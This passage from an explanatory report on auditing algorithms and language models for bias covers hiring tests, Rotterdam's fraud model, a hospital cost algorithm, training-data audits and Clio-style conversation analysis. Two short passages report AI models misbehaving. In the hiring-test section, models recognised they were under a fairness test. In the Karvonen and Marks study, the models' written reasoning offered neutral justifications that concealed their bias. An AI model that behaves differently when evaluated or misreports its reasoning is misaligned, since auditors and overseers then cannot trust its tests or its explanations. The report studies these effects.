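The remedy is to investigate a random sample of unflagged applications from each group. If investigators picked 100 of the 800 unflagged applications and found 25 that deserved investigation, the auditor could estimate that about 200 of the 800 did. But this means investigating people whom nobody suspects, and welfare investigations can be traumatic. Re-investigating the files without consequences for the applicants, as Amsterdam did with the flagged ones before its pilot, would reduce the harm.

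### When the recorded outcome is itself biased

Measuring errors also requires accurate records of what happened. COMPAS was supposed to predict reoffending, but the records show only the offences that came to the authorities' attention. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, comparisons of error rates can mislead.

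The distortion can even make the more heavily policed group look better treated. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people behave identically. In each, 400 people reoffend, and a tool flags 400 people, of whom 240 reoffend. Police catch 75% of the reoffenders in the first group and 50% in the second:

| | True figure, both groups | Recorded, first group | Recorded, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 30% | 20% |
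| False discovery rate | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 27% | 31% | 35% |

The tool treats both groups identically, but it appears to wrongly flag more people in the second group because more of that group's offenders were never caught, and those it flagged are counted as errors.

Amsterdam's labels had a different weakness, because officials could also record a problem where there was none. The city admitted that deciding what was "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. Lighthouse Reports raises the possibility that caseworkers wrongly gave that label to non-Dutch people more often. If they did, some non-Dutch applicants counted as correctly flagged in the confusion matrix were really false positives.

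Relatively few such errors would change the result. If about 9% of the 3,536 non-Dutch applicants in that row had the wrong label, and all the Dutch labels were correct, the two groups would have the same false discovery rate and the apparent bias against Dutch applicants would disappear. The gap in false positive rates would also be wider than in the published figures. To settle this, the city would need other investigators to rejudge a sample of the old cases without seeing the applicants' nationality or the original verdict, since more calculation with the same labels can't resolve it.

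## Testing a system with matched inputs

Comparing errors requires the deployer's records and the correct answer for each case. An auditor who has neither can run a *matched-input test*, which means submitting invented cases that are identical except for one trait and comparing the results. In a test of a hiring system, for example, the auditor doesn't need to know whether an applicant deserves an interview, because two applicants with the same record should get the same answer.

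The method comes from field experiments on employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan applied for 1,112 jobs in Boston and Chicago. They sent four invented applications for each job, two with Black-sounding names and two with white-sounding names. Employers called back the applicants with Black-sounding names 3.1 percentage points less often, according to *Audits as Evidence* (2019). Four applications per job were too few to provide good evidence about any one employer.

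### The experiment on 108 companies

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) used more than 83,000 invented job applications to find out which companies discriminate. They aimed to apply for 125 entry-level jobs at each of 108 companies. Every job at a company was in a different county, so one biased manager was unlikely to account for the company's result. Each job received up to four pairs of applications, usually a day or two apart. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one.

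Employers contacted about 25% of the applicants with white names and 23% of those with Black names within 30 days. The gap varied widely between companies. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

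Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants while limiting the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Many others may have escaped detection because each company received at most about 1,000 applications. With two groups of 500, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 2.7 percentage points, wider than the average gap in the experiment. A follow-up paper, *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023), graded 97 of the companies. The five with the worst grade contacted white applicants 22% more often than Black applicants, while the 11 with the best grade showed very small gaps.

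The experiment tested whole hiring systems, including any software that screened the applications. But the gaps varied little between the vendors whose software ran the companies' application websites, so Kline and colleagues doubt that screening algorithms explain why the gaps differed between companies.

### Adapting the method to language models

An employer would notice two copies of the same application, so Kline and colleagues gave each applicant a random school, work history and age, and relied on the differences to even out over thousands of applications. A language model can judge each version in a separate session, which lets an auditor use exact copies. The steps are:

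1. Choose a signal for the trait, such as a name, a pronoun, a dialect or a plain statement of the person's group.
2. Write realistic cases or adapt real ones, and include plenty that could go either way. An outstanding applicant may get an interview under any name, so a test made up of such cases could miss a bias.
3. Copy each case, change only the signal and submit the two versions separately.
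4. Where the system chooses from a list, vary the order of the options.
5. Submit some cases again without changing anything, to see how much the answers vary on their own.
6. Compare the two versions of each case and test whether the differences lean one way more than luck would explain.

Matched inputs can easily differ in more than the signal. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. They asked five mostly older models to estimate each person's salary. On average, the models' estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. But the male and female versions also differed in wording. For example, men were more likely to be described as "decisive" and women as "empathetic".

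To separate the two influences, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and varied the wording independently of the name, title and pronouns. They tested four models, each acting as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while the male name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in only four. The gap in the first result came largely from the adjectives and job descriptions, but someone who saw only that result could have blamed the names.

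The order in which candidates are listed can affect a model's ranking as much as their names do. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked models to rank four candidates at a time, and the candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place. That was roughly twice the largest effect of race they measured on the same task, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. If one group's names always came first, an auditor could mistake the effect of order for bias in that group's favor.

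### Testing the pairs

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of job applications, one version with a man's name and one with a woman's:

| | Woman accepted | Woman rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Man accepted | 480 | 60 |
| Man rejected | 30 | 430 |

In 910 pairs the two versions got the same answer, which tells the auditor nothing about which name the model favours. The other 90 went against the woman 60 times and in her favour 30 times. If the name made no difference, these 90 should split about evenly, like coin tosses. *McNemar's test* measures how far they depart from an even split. If *b* is the number of pairs that went one way and *c* the number that went the other:

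χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

By the usual convention, a value of 3.84 or more is statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a value of 10 or more about twice in 1,000 tries. Some analysts make a small correction by subtracting 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 9.3 here.

The model accepted 54% of the men and 51% of the women. If these had been 2,000 unrelated applicants, luck would produce a gap at least that wide about 18% of the time. Matching makes the test much more sensitive because it removes the differences between applicants.

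Some of the 90 changed answers may be due to chance rather than the name, because many models can give different answers to the same question. This random variation favors the man in some pairs and the woman in others. Submitting identical copies shows how often answers change by chance. If identical copies also disagree in 6% of cases, compared with 9% when the name changes, most of the 90 changes are probably noise, although the lean against women still needs an explanation.

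Noise is even more misleading when a test compares several groups. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave each applicant six different names and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In an early draft, they divided that gap by the difference between two runs of the same case, got about 2.4, and took it as evidence of substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random scores are typically about 2.25 times as far apart as two random scores, so nearly all of the apparent bias came from the calculation. Their corrected method includes a test that shuffles the group labels within each applicant's scores thousands of times and checks how often the shuffled labels produce a gap between group averages as wide as the real one.

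### What hiring tests have found

Researchers began sending fabricated applicants to chatbots soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) tested ChatGPT with male and female applicants from nine ethnic groups. Later studies disagreed, as Keita and colleagues recount. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that rank résumés by how well they match a job, and found that the models favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases. Another study found that language models favoured white over Hispanic applicants. Yet in a 2025 study of about 361,000 résumés, a GPT model scored women higher and Black men lower.

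These studies used different models, cases and questions, which makes it hard to tell why they disagreed. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put the same question to 14 models. They took about 6,000 real US job postings, created four pairs of applicants for each, and told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no. That gave 24,024 pairs per model for race and twice as many for gender. Five of the models illustrate the range:

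| Model | White minus Black acceptance rate, in points | Male minus female acceptance rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5 favoured white applicants in 953 pairs and Black applicants in 443, a gap about as wide as the one in the experiment on 108 companies. No later model significantly favoured white or male applicants. Most slightly favoured Black and female applicants. The widest gaps were 3.01 points for race, in a small Llama model, and 5.80 points for gender, in Claude 3 Haiku. The newest OpenAI model showed no clear gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train models to behave first reversed the bias and then reduced it. Their results are consistent with that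 explanation, but they didn't test it, and only one of their models dates from 2023.

Other researchers have found the same reversal for gender. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites work by Rozado, who tested 22 models on 70 professions and found that nearly all the models favored women. The paper also suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the auditor frames the task and on gendered language in the job description.

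Adding realistic context to a test can also create a gap between groups. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with simple tests in which models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, when told to avoid bias, treated applicants almost equally. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female applicants. The models' written reasoning contained neutral-sounding justifications, so reading it would not have exposed the bias.

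Vohra and Ravikiran tested five more recent models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests. They varied only the names and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. After they corrected for testing many gaps at once, none of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant. In job shortlisting, the estimated gap between Black and white applicants was 0.2 points, and the data ruled out a gap much larger than half a point.

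The researchers added artificial gaps to the triage rankings to check that their test could detect a real one. The test measured an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. Extra hiring data ruled out a ranking penalty of more than about 0.05 places. In lending and triage, the study could have missed penalties several times as large.

This null result is consistent with what Karvonen and Marks found, because Vohra and Ravikiran used short instructions without the kind of company detail that had produced the gaps. It is also consistent with the salary gaps in the study by Keita and colleagues, which used different models and a different question. A model asked to estimate someone's salary may reproduce the existing pay gap between men and women, even if it would accept both for interview.

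### Agents and decision models

An AI agent carries out tasks instead of only answering questions, so small biases could build up over many steps. Morla and colleagues compared 7,909 decisions from four models, using prompts that asked the model to decide at once, reason first, simulate a panel or say whether it needed more information. Bias did not rise steadily as the prompts became more elaborate. However, each decision was a single answer and the models carried nothing out, so the study did not test what happens over a long task.

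Of the 34 combinations of model, prompt and type of decision tested, four showed a consistent difference between groups, all in hiring. In each, applicants with white male names had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. In one combination, the model accepted 50% of the white men and 65% of the Black women, an impact ratio of 0.77. The difference was only seven decisions out of 48, although the ratio makes it look serious.

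Some newer products return only a choice or a score, with probabilities, for other software to act on. The best known is Jev, which TypeSafe AI launched in September 2026. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev a pricing task in which they changed the customer's name and then stated the customer's ethnicity and gender. Across 25,000 responses, there were only small differences between groups. Irrelevant details did affect its judgements elsewhere. When asked to sentence a shoplifter after a mention of a roll of two dice, Jev gave an average sentence of 6.3 months for a roll of 2 and 6.8 months for a roll of 12.

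*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested 12 models, including Jev, on 1,638,000 decisions. One set of questions described two people from different groups without giving enough information to say which of them had done something, so the right answer was "unknown". Of the 143 bias scores across the models and kinds of group, 97 were statistically significant, and 94 leaned towards the stereotype. Swapping two answer options changed from 0% to 72.6% of a model's choices.

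Jev gave the right answer to 99.5% of these questions, but among the other answers it tended to assign higher probabilities to the stereotyped ones. That matters if a deployer's software acts on the probabilities, or if its list of options has no "unknown". Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study in which removing that option led to confident stereotyped choices. They also describe a vendor's matched test in which swapping pronouns shifted verdicts about occupations by 1% to 18% across Jev and one other model, whereas another matched test, of Jev on 150 scenarios, found no demographic effect.

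### Everyday choices

Most of these tests concern decisions that regulators already watch. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for bias in everyday activities, such as shopping and childcare, taken from a US government survey of how people spend their time. For each activity, GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable options. The researchers had the model play 20 invented people from each of several racial, gender or political groups, and recorded which option each one chose.

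They found 506 situations with significant differences. In one, only a quarter of the characters described as very conservative completed the census online, while all the others did. Across 20 situations, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels such as apps and forms 40% of the time, against 57% for white, Black and Asian characters. The experiment tested how the model plays members of a group, not how it serves them. But an assistant that assumed a real user preferred less formal channels might phone a clinic instead of booking online, leaving that person with fewer records if something went wrong.

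The 506 cases can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are, because the researchers searched for gaps and rewrote situations that showed none. Two other models reproduced the order of the groups in more than 90% of the 306 cases the researchers reran, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them. But the reruns used the same invented people, so some gaps may come from other details about those people.

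The researchers also asked 500 members of the public to compare pairs of these 306 cases and choose which one more urgently needed review, which produced 8,010 choices. People gave priority to decisions with higher stakes and to cases where everyone in a group had made the same choice. The size of the gap between groups affected their choices only when the groups were political. Participants who judged the same pair agreed 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Some also dismissed a gap because it matched their own stereotypes. One, for example, found it believable that women would set off a siren when a stranger knocked. These results suggest that public judgement is a poor way to rule cases out, though it can add cases that experts would overlook.

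### Objections to matched tests

Critics point out that a name can suggest a person's class or age as well as race, so an employer or model might be reacting to one of those instead. Kline and colleagues chose names that were common among people born in the late 1970s and assigned ages at random, which kept stated age from differing between the groups. They also found no detectable difference in how employers treated different first names within the same race and sex, even though such names vary in the family backgrounds they suggest.

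That is a good reply to the idea that a few unusual names produced the gap, but a weaker one to the possibility that employers associate all distinctively Black names with lower income. When Morla and colleagues asked people about the names they had used, the class people perceived tracked the race each name was meant to signal. Kline and colleagues add that courts are likely to treat an employer's assumptions about the productivity of people with Black names as a pretext. Because extra queries cost little, an auditor of a language model can also vary class separately by giving the same names to applicants from richer and poorer districts.

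Another complaint is that invented cases may not resemble real ones. The employers in the Kline experiment evidently found the applicants plausible, since they contacted nearly one in four. The problem is bigger for tests of language models. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision. When they showed models four identical applications under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. When they asked what the request was for, the models' answers usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. Candidates who differed only in a hobby were also ranked equal, so the ties are not evidence about the effect of race. Mixing applications of different quality made the test much harder to spot.

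Even with realistic applications, these studies don't reproduce a hiring product, because nearly all of them tested general-purpose models with instructions the researchers had written. A vendor adds its own instructions, filters and cutoffs, which outsiders usually can't see, but a vendor or deployer can run the same pairs of applications through the finished product. An auditor who has the model file can test it with real records instead of invented ones, as journalists did with copies of Rotterdam's dataset.

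A system can pass a matched test and still produce unequal outcomes, which is the method's most important limitation. The pymetrics models scored game results and did not use names, so changing a name would not have changed a score, yet many positions showed adverse impact. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) shows the same problem with census records, treating an income above $50,000 as selection for a job. He changed each person's sex, race and age group to those of the advantaged group, rescored everyone and corrected the decisions that changed. The impact ratio rose substantially but remained too low to count as legal parity, because education, working hours and type of employer also differed between groups.

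Testers could also vary signals of race other than names. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college or a mostly white one, and the models' decisions still showed bias. But an applicant's college can also be evidence about their education, so changing it doesn't isolate race.

Matched tests and counts of real decisions measure different things. If changing only the name changes the decision, the company can't attribute the difference to the applicants' qualifications, because those were the same. Selection rates among real applicants may differ widely between groups even when changing the name has no effect, and the auditor then has to examine the other inputs and the outcome the model learned to predict.

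## Tracing a pattern to the training data

A gap between a lender's approval rates for two groups may come from choices made before the model was trained. Someone chose which past cases to train it on, which facts to record about each case and which outcome to predict, and any of these choices can put a group at a disadvantage.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a report for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to be poorer and live further from work, traffic will make them late more often. A model trained on that label would rank them lower even if they did the job better than their colleagues.

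Labels can also be copies of old decisions. In the 1980s St George's, a British medical school, built a program to sort applications and trained it on its own past admissions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the staff who made those decisions had. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the bias, since it would have compared the program's choices with the same biased decisions.

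*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test for this problem. The auditor picks at least one outcome that the model may legitimately predict, such as students' later grades, and one that it should not, such as race. The auditor then adjusts the model's scores to fit each outcome and compares the average prediction errors. The model passes only if its error for race is larger than its error for every legitimate outcome, by more than chance would explain. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. A failure is inconclusive because the test can miss a real difference. Passing rules out only one fault, so the model may still have others, such as unequal error rates.

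### Inside Rotterdam's fraud model

Rotterdam built its welfare-fraud model with the consulting firm Accenture. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model file and most of the training data, which allowed it to examine how the version from 2020 and 2021 worked. The model used 315 facts about each recipient, including age, sex, district and language skills, along with caseworkers' comments on things like physical appearance. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) reports that the inputs also included the length of a person's last romantic relationship and how often they had emailed the city.

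The model consists of 500 *decision trees*. Each tree applies up to nine tests to a person's data, such as whether they are female. Each result determines the next test, and the last result determines the number the tree gives that person. The training program builds the trees one after another, so that each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. To score a person, the model adds up their 500 numbers and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The same fact can affect two people's scores very differently, so an auditor has to run cases through the model to learn how that fact affects scores.

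Officials ranked the city's 30,000 or so recipients by score and referred the top tenth for investigation. The city investigated about 1,000 people a year on average, and might not investigate the same person two years running. Some people only had to send in documents, but investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes.

The training data covered people the city had already investigated, each labeled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes fraud" label included honest mistakes. The city had found these people through random checks, anonymous tips, investigations of particular groups and the model's own earlier selections. Lighthouse Reports points out that mixing these sources can create a false pattern. Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women break the rules. The city checks 1,000 men at random and finds 200 violations. It checks 500 women at random and finds 100,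 then checks another 500 women after tips and finds 250. The records show violations by 35% of the women checked and 20% of the men, so a model trained on them will treat being a woman as a sign of fraud. Nobody outside the city knows which groups this affected in practice.

People under 27 made up nearly 7% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative training dataset of the same size would have contained about 880 of them. The actual dataset contained 52. Yet age affected the score more than any other factor, and younger people scored higher, so the model was harshest on a group with very little training data.

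### Two tests that answer different questions

Lighthouse Reports tested each variable in two ways. The first test scored the real people in the training data and compared groups, such as men and women. The second made two copies of the whole dataset, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and scored both. Three of the results show how far the tests can differ:

| | Comparing real groups | Changing only the trait |
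|---|---|---|
| Parents' share of the top tenth, relative to their share of the dataset | almost 1.7 times | 1.09 times (with one child) |
| Women's average score minus men's | 0.01 | almost 0.02 |
| Chance of being flagged without having passed the Dutch requirement, relative to having passed | almost 2 times | more than 1.5 times |

Parents ended up in the top tenth of scores far more often than other people, mostly because of facts that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Being a parent explains only a little of the difference. Being female raised a person's score by almost 0.02, but other differences between women and men, which may have included better Dutch among women, cancelled about half of the increase. Comparing only the actual scores of women and men would therefore underestimate how much the model penalised women for their sex.

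Changing one trait in a person's record shows only whether the model uses that trait, so finding out who is likely to face an investigation requires comparing real groups. Rotterdam's model had no ethnicity field to change, but it had about 20 language variables. When the reporters changed the Dutch proficiency variables together, the same people were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged with poor Dutch as with good Dutch.

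The city eventually accepted that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for origin. Nationally, 51% of people on municipal welfare have a non-Western migration background. The proxy is imperfect because, as the city noted, some residents born in the Netherlands also have low literacy. Blank fields could also count against people with weak Dutch. Caseworkers were less likely to record comments about them on matters such as "attitude", and in one profile the missing comments raised the score slightly.

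The reporters also changed several traits at once. When they gave everyone in the dataset the profile of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they gave everyone the profile of a single Dutch man. This ratio is an extreme case, because the reporters built the profiles partly from traits they already knew would raise or lower a score.

### What the Rotterdam tests leave open

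Because the city withheld the fraud labels, neither test can rule out that young people score higher because they break the rules more often. The model's overall performance weakens that explanation, since the city's own evaluation found it only 50% better at finding fraud than picking people at random. Random checks had found violations by about 21% of recipients, so if the 50% applies to that figure, about two-thirds of the investigations the model prompted would have found nothing.

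The exact ratios are also unreliable, because about half the people in the training data had the fraud label and scores were higher than in the real population. Changing one trait at a time can produce profiles that are rare in reality, such as a parent over 60 with a young child.

To check their results, the reporters repeated the tests on artificial records that imitated the training data. Most of the results held, but when they compared men and women as groups, men were now slightly more likely to be flagged. Changing only the person's sex still gave women higher scores, so that finding is more reliable than the gap between the groups.

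### The health algorithm that predicted cost

Rotterdam's reporters suspected the labels but could not test them. A few years earlier, researchers in the United States had been able to test the labels behind a commercial product that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had the product's scores, most of the information behind them and the patients' later medical records. The product was Impact Pro, sold by the health services company Optum, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*.

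The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Among the 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients studied, Black patients at the score where automatic selection began had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

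The algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost in the following year. It did not use race, and it predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients all reduce the care Black patients receive. The algorithm's scores therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though they predicted cost accurately.

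To measure the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, and changed only the outcome each one predicted:

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
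| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group also accounted for more of the total illness and less of the total cost.

The larger rise reported in the study's abstract, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation, not from changing the label. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. It used the patients' actual health, which a hospital could not know when selecting them.

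Doctors had the final say over enrolment, but their decisions did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

### What followed the health study

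The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. These figures come from a test of a new label, so they don't show how patients' care later changed.

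New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, either to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it, Government Technology reported. The company replied, correctly, that the researchers had confirmed that its model predicted cost well, but the objection was to predicting cost at all.

Later research has looked for ways to deal with a bad label when a better one is hard to get. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that giving a model more information can make it worse. Their main example is a model that predicts arrests as a substitute for crime. Suppose two people have two arrests each, but police catch half of all offences in the first person's neighbourhood and a quarter in the second's. The first has probably committed four offences and the second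 eight. If the average is six offences in both places and each person moves halfway towards it, the first will commit five offences next and the second seven. Police will arrest the first person 2.5 times on average and the second 1.75 times. A model given only their past arrests would rate them equally, but one also given their neighbourhoods would rate the first person as the higher risk, even though the second will commit more offences.

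So the person in the heavily policed area is more likely to be arrested again but will commit fewer offences. Adding the neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend leaving out any input that, among people who are otherwise alike, correlates with the recorded outcome and the true outcome in opposite directions. This rule is hard to apply because nobody has recorded the true outcome, so someone has to make an assumption about it.

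They also tried this on artificial records, released by Obermeyer and colleagues, that imitate the hospital's. Both of their models predicted cost, but one left out past spending and demographic details. Whatever the size of the programme, the simpler model found more of the patients who later had at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients.

Checking a label may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) introduces AEquity, a method that compares how well possible labels work for each group. The paper reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available records and balanced by race, was enough to choose the least biased of the three outcomes.

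### Searching the data behind generative models

A generative model has no single label like cost or fraud for an auditor to question. Its developers train it on collections of text or images, mostly from the web, that are too large for anyone to go through in full, so researchers have searched them for particular words. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) reviews work in which Birhane and colleagues found a significant amount of hateful text in the captions of two public image collections. Díaz and colleagues studied how often terms for queer identities appeared alongside sexualised content. But captions often don't mention the sex or race of the people in a picture, so a search of the text misses much of what the training images show.

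Girrbach and colleagues therefore labelled the people in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images that developers have used to train image models, by apparent sex and race. Their software found about 200 million people who appeared large enough in the images to classify. Three AI models labelled a sample of them, and the researchers used the cases where the models agreed to train classifiers for the rest.

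About 42% of the people appeared to be men and 35% women. White people made up about 28%, four times as many as the next largest group, Black people, while more than half had no visible sign of race that the classifier could use. The researchers then took all images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime and compared the people in them with the collection as a whole:

| Apparent group | Share of crime-related images, compared with share of the collection |
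|---|---|
| Men | 57% higher |
| Middle Eastern people | 206% higher |
| Black people | 51% higher |
| White people | 22% lower |
| East Asian people | 22% lower |

The figures for race are less certain than those for sex. Two people who labelled a sample by race agreed with each other barely more often than with the classifier. The researchers also found the classifier's training examples by searching captions for words such as country names, so the classifier may partly respond to the setting of a photograph. In addition, a caption containing a crime word may not describe the person in the picture as a criminal.

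### Does the output follow the data?

Girrbach and colleagues tested whether such patterns carry over into models, using thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor". For each word, they took the matching LAION images that showed only men or only women and calculated the share that showed women. They then generated pictures of each kind of person with two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and calculated the share of women again. In a linear fit, the share in LAION accounted for about 64% of the variation in the share in the generated pictures. For CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the figure was between 57% and 71%, depending on the test images.

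The paper summarises this as predicting 60–70% of the models' gender bias, but that percentage isn't the share of the bias that the data caused. Suppose women appear in 10%, 50% and 90% of the training images for three jobs, and a model draws them 0%, 50% and 100% of the time. A straight line predicts the model's output perfectly, even though the model has exaggerated the skew in the first and third jobs. The Stable Diffusion models had also been trained on parts of a larger, related collection, so the researchers had to assume its contents were similar. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few images of people who weren't white matched the words.

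Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues did something similar for politics in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025). They sampled the public training data of three families of language models and used other AI models to sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Only about 5% of the documents used in the first and largest stage of training leaned either way, and left-leaning ones were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. Among the example conversations used to turn one of the models into an assistant, left-leaning ones were 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones.

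The researchers also worked out which side the documents took on eight issues, including migration and welfare, and asked the models to respond to 239 policy statements. Positions in the data and in the models' answers were strongly correlated, at 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. If each issue counts as one observation, there are only eight observations, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.98.

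The three collections also contained very similar positions on the issues, so comparing the models can't show whether a different mix of documents would have produced models with different politics.

Later training can change what a model does, so skewed web data alone doesn't prove that the finished product is skewed. Later training may explain why Gao and colleagues found that racial bias in hiring decisions reversed in newer models. Ceron and colleagues found that most of the political positions were present after the first stage of training and lasted through the later ones. But the later data leaned even further left, so the study doesn't show whether data leaning the other way would have reversed them.

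Balancing the data does not guarantee fair output. If a hospital trained a cost model on equal numbers of Black and white patients, the Black patients in its records would still have cost less than equally ill white patients. Amsterdam reweighted its training records, but the error rates in its live pilot were still unequal.

The best evidence that the data causes a pattern comes from changing the data and retraining the model. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this with little computing power because their models were small. Girrbach and colleagues note that answering some of the questions they left open would require training CLIP from scratch. For most commercial chatbots, outsiders can't even count what is in the training data, because developers keep it private, although some laws now require them to publish a summary. In Rotterdam, the model was small enough to retrain and Lighthouse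 Reports had the code, but it lacked the fraud labels it needed to run the experiment.

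## Finding harm spread thinly across chatbots and feeds

Outsiders can't see most of a commercial chatbot's training data, but the company that runs it has records of what it tells people. Chatbots give advice and social media feeds rank posts, so their records contain no approvals or refusals to count. An analyst who wants to measure the rate of harm must first define a harmful conversation or post, then find a way to recognise one among millions.

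### Reading conversations in bulk

No team could read that many conversations, and many users would object if one tried. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, uses language models to do the reading:

1. A model notes a few facts about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each note into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then groups the conversations whose numbers are close together.
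3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary.
4. The system discards groups with too few conversations or users, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information.
5. Analysts see the remaining summaries and the size of each group, but not the conversations.

Analysing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, the system sorted them with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Judging whether a conversation harmed someone is harder than sorting by topic. The method also exposed a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write spam for search engines, a pattern that wouldn't have been visible in any single conversation.

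Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final summaries of 5,000 conversations, but they acknowledge that the system doesn't formally guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone could extract private information from such summaries, so showing people only totals doesn't make the data safe.

### The disempowerment study

To count a particular harm, analysts write a scale for it and have a model rate each conversation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who's in Charge?* with 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

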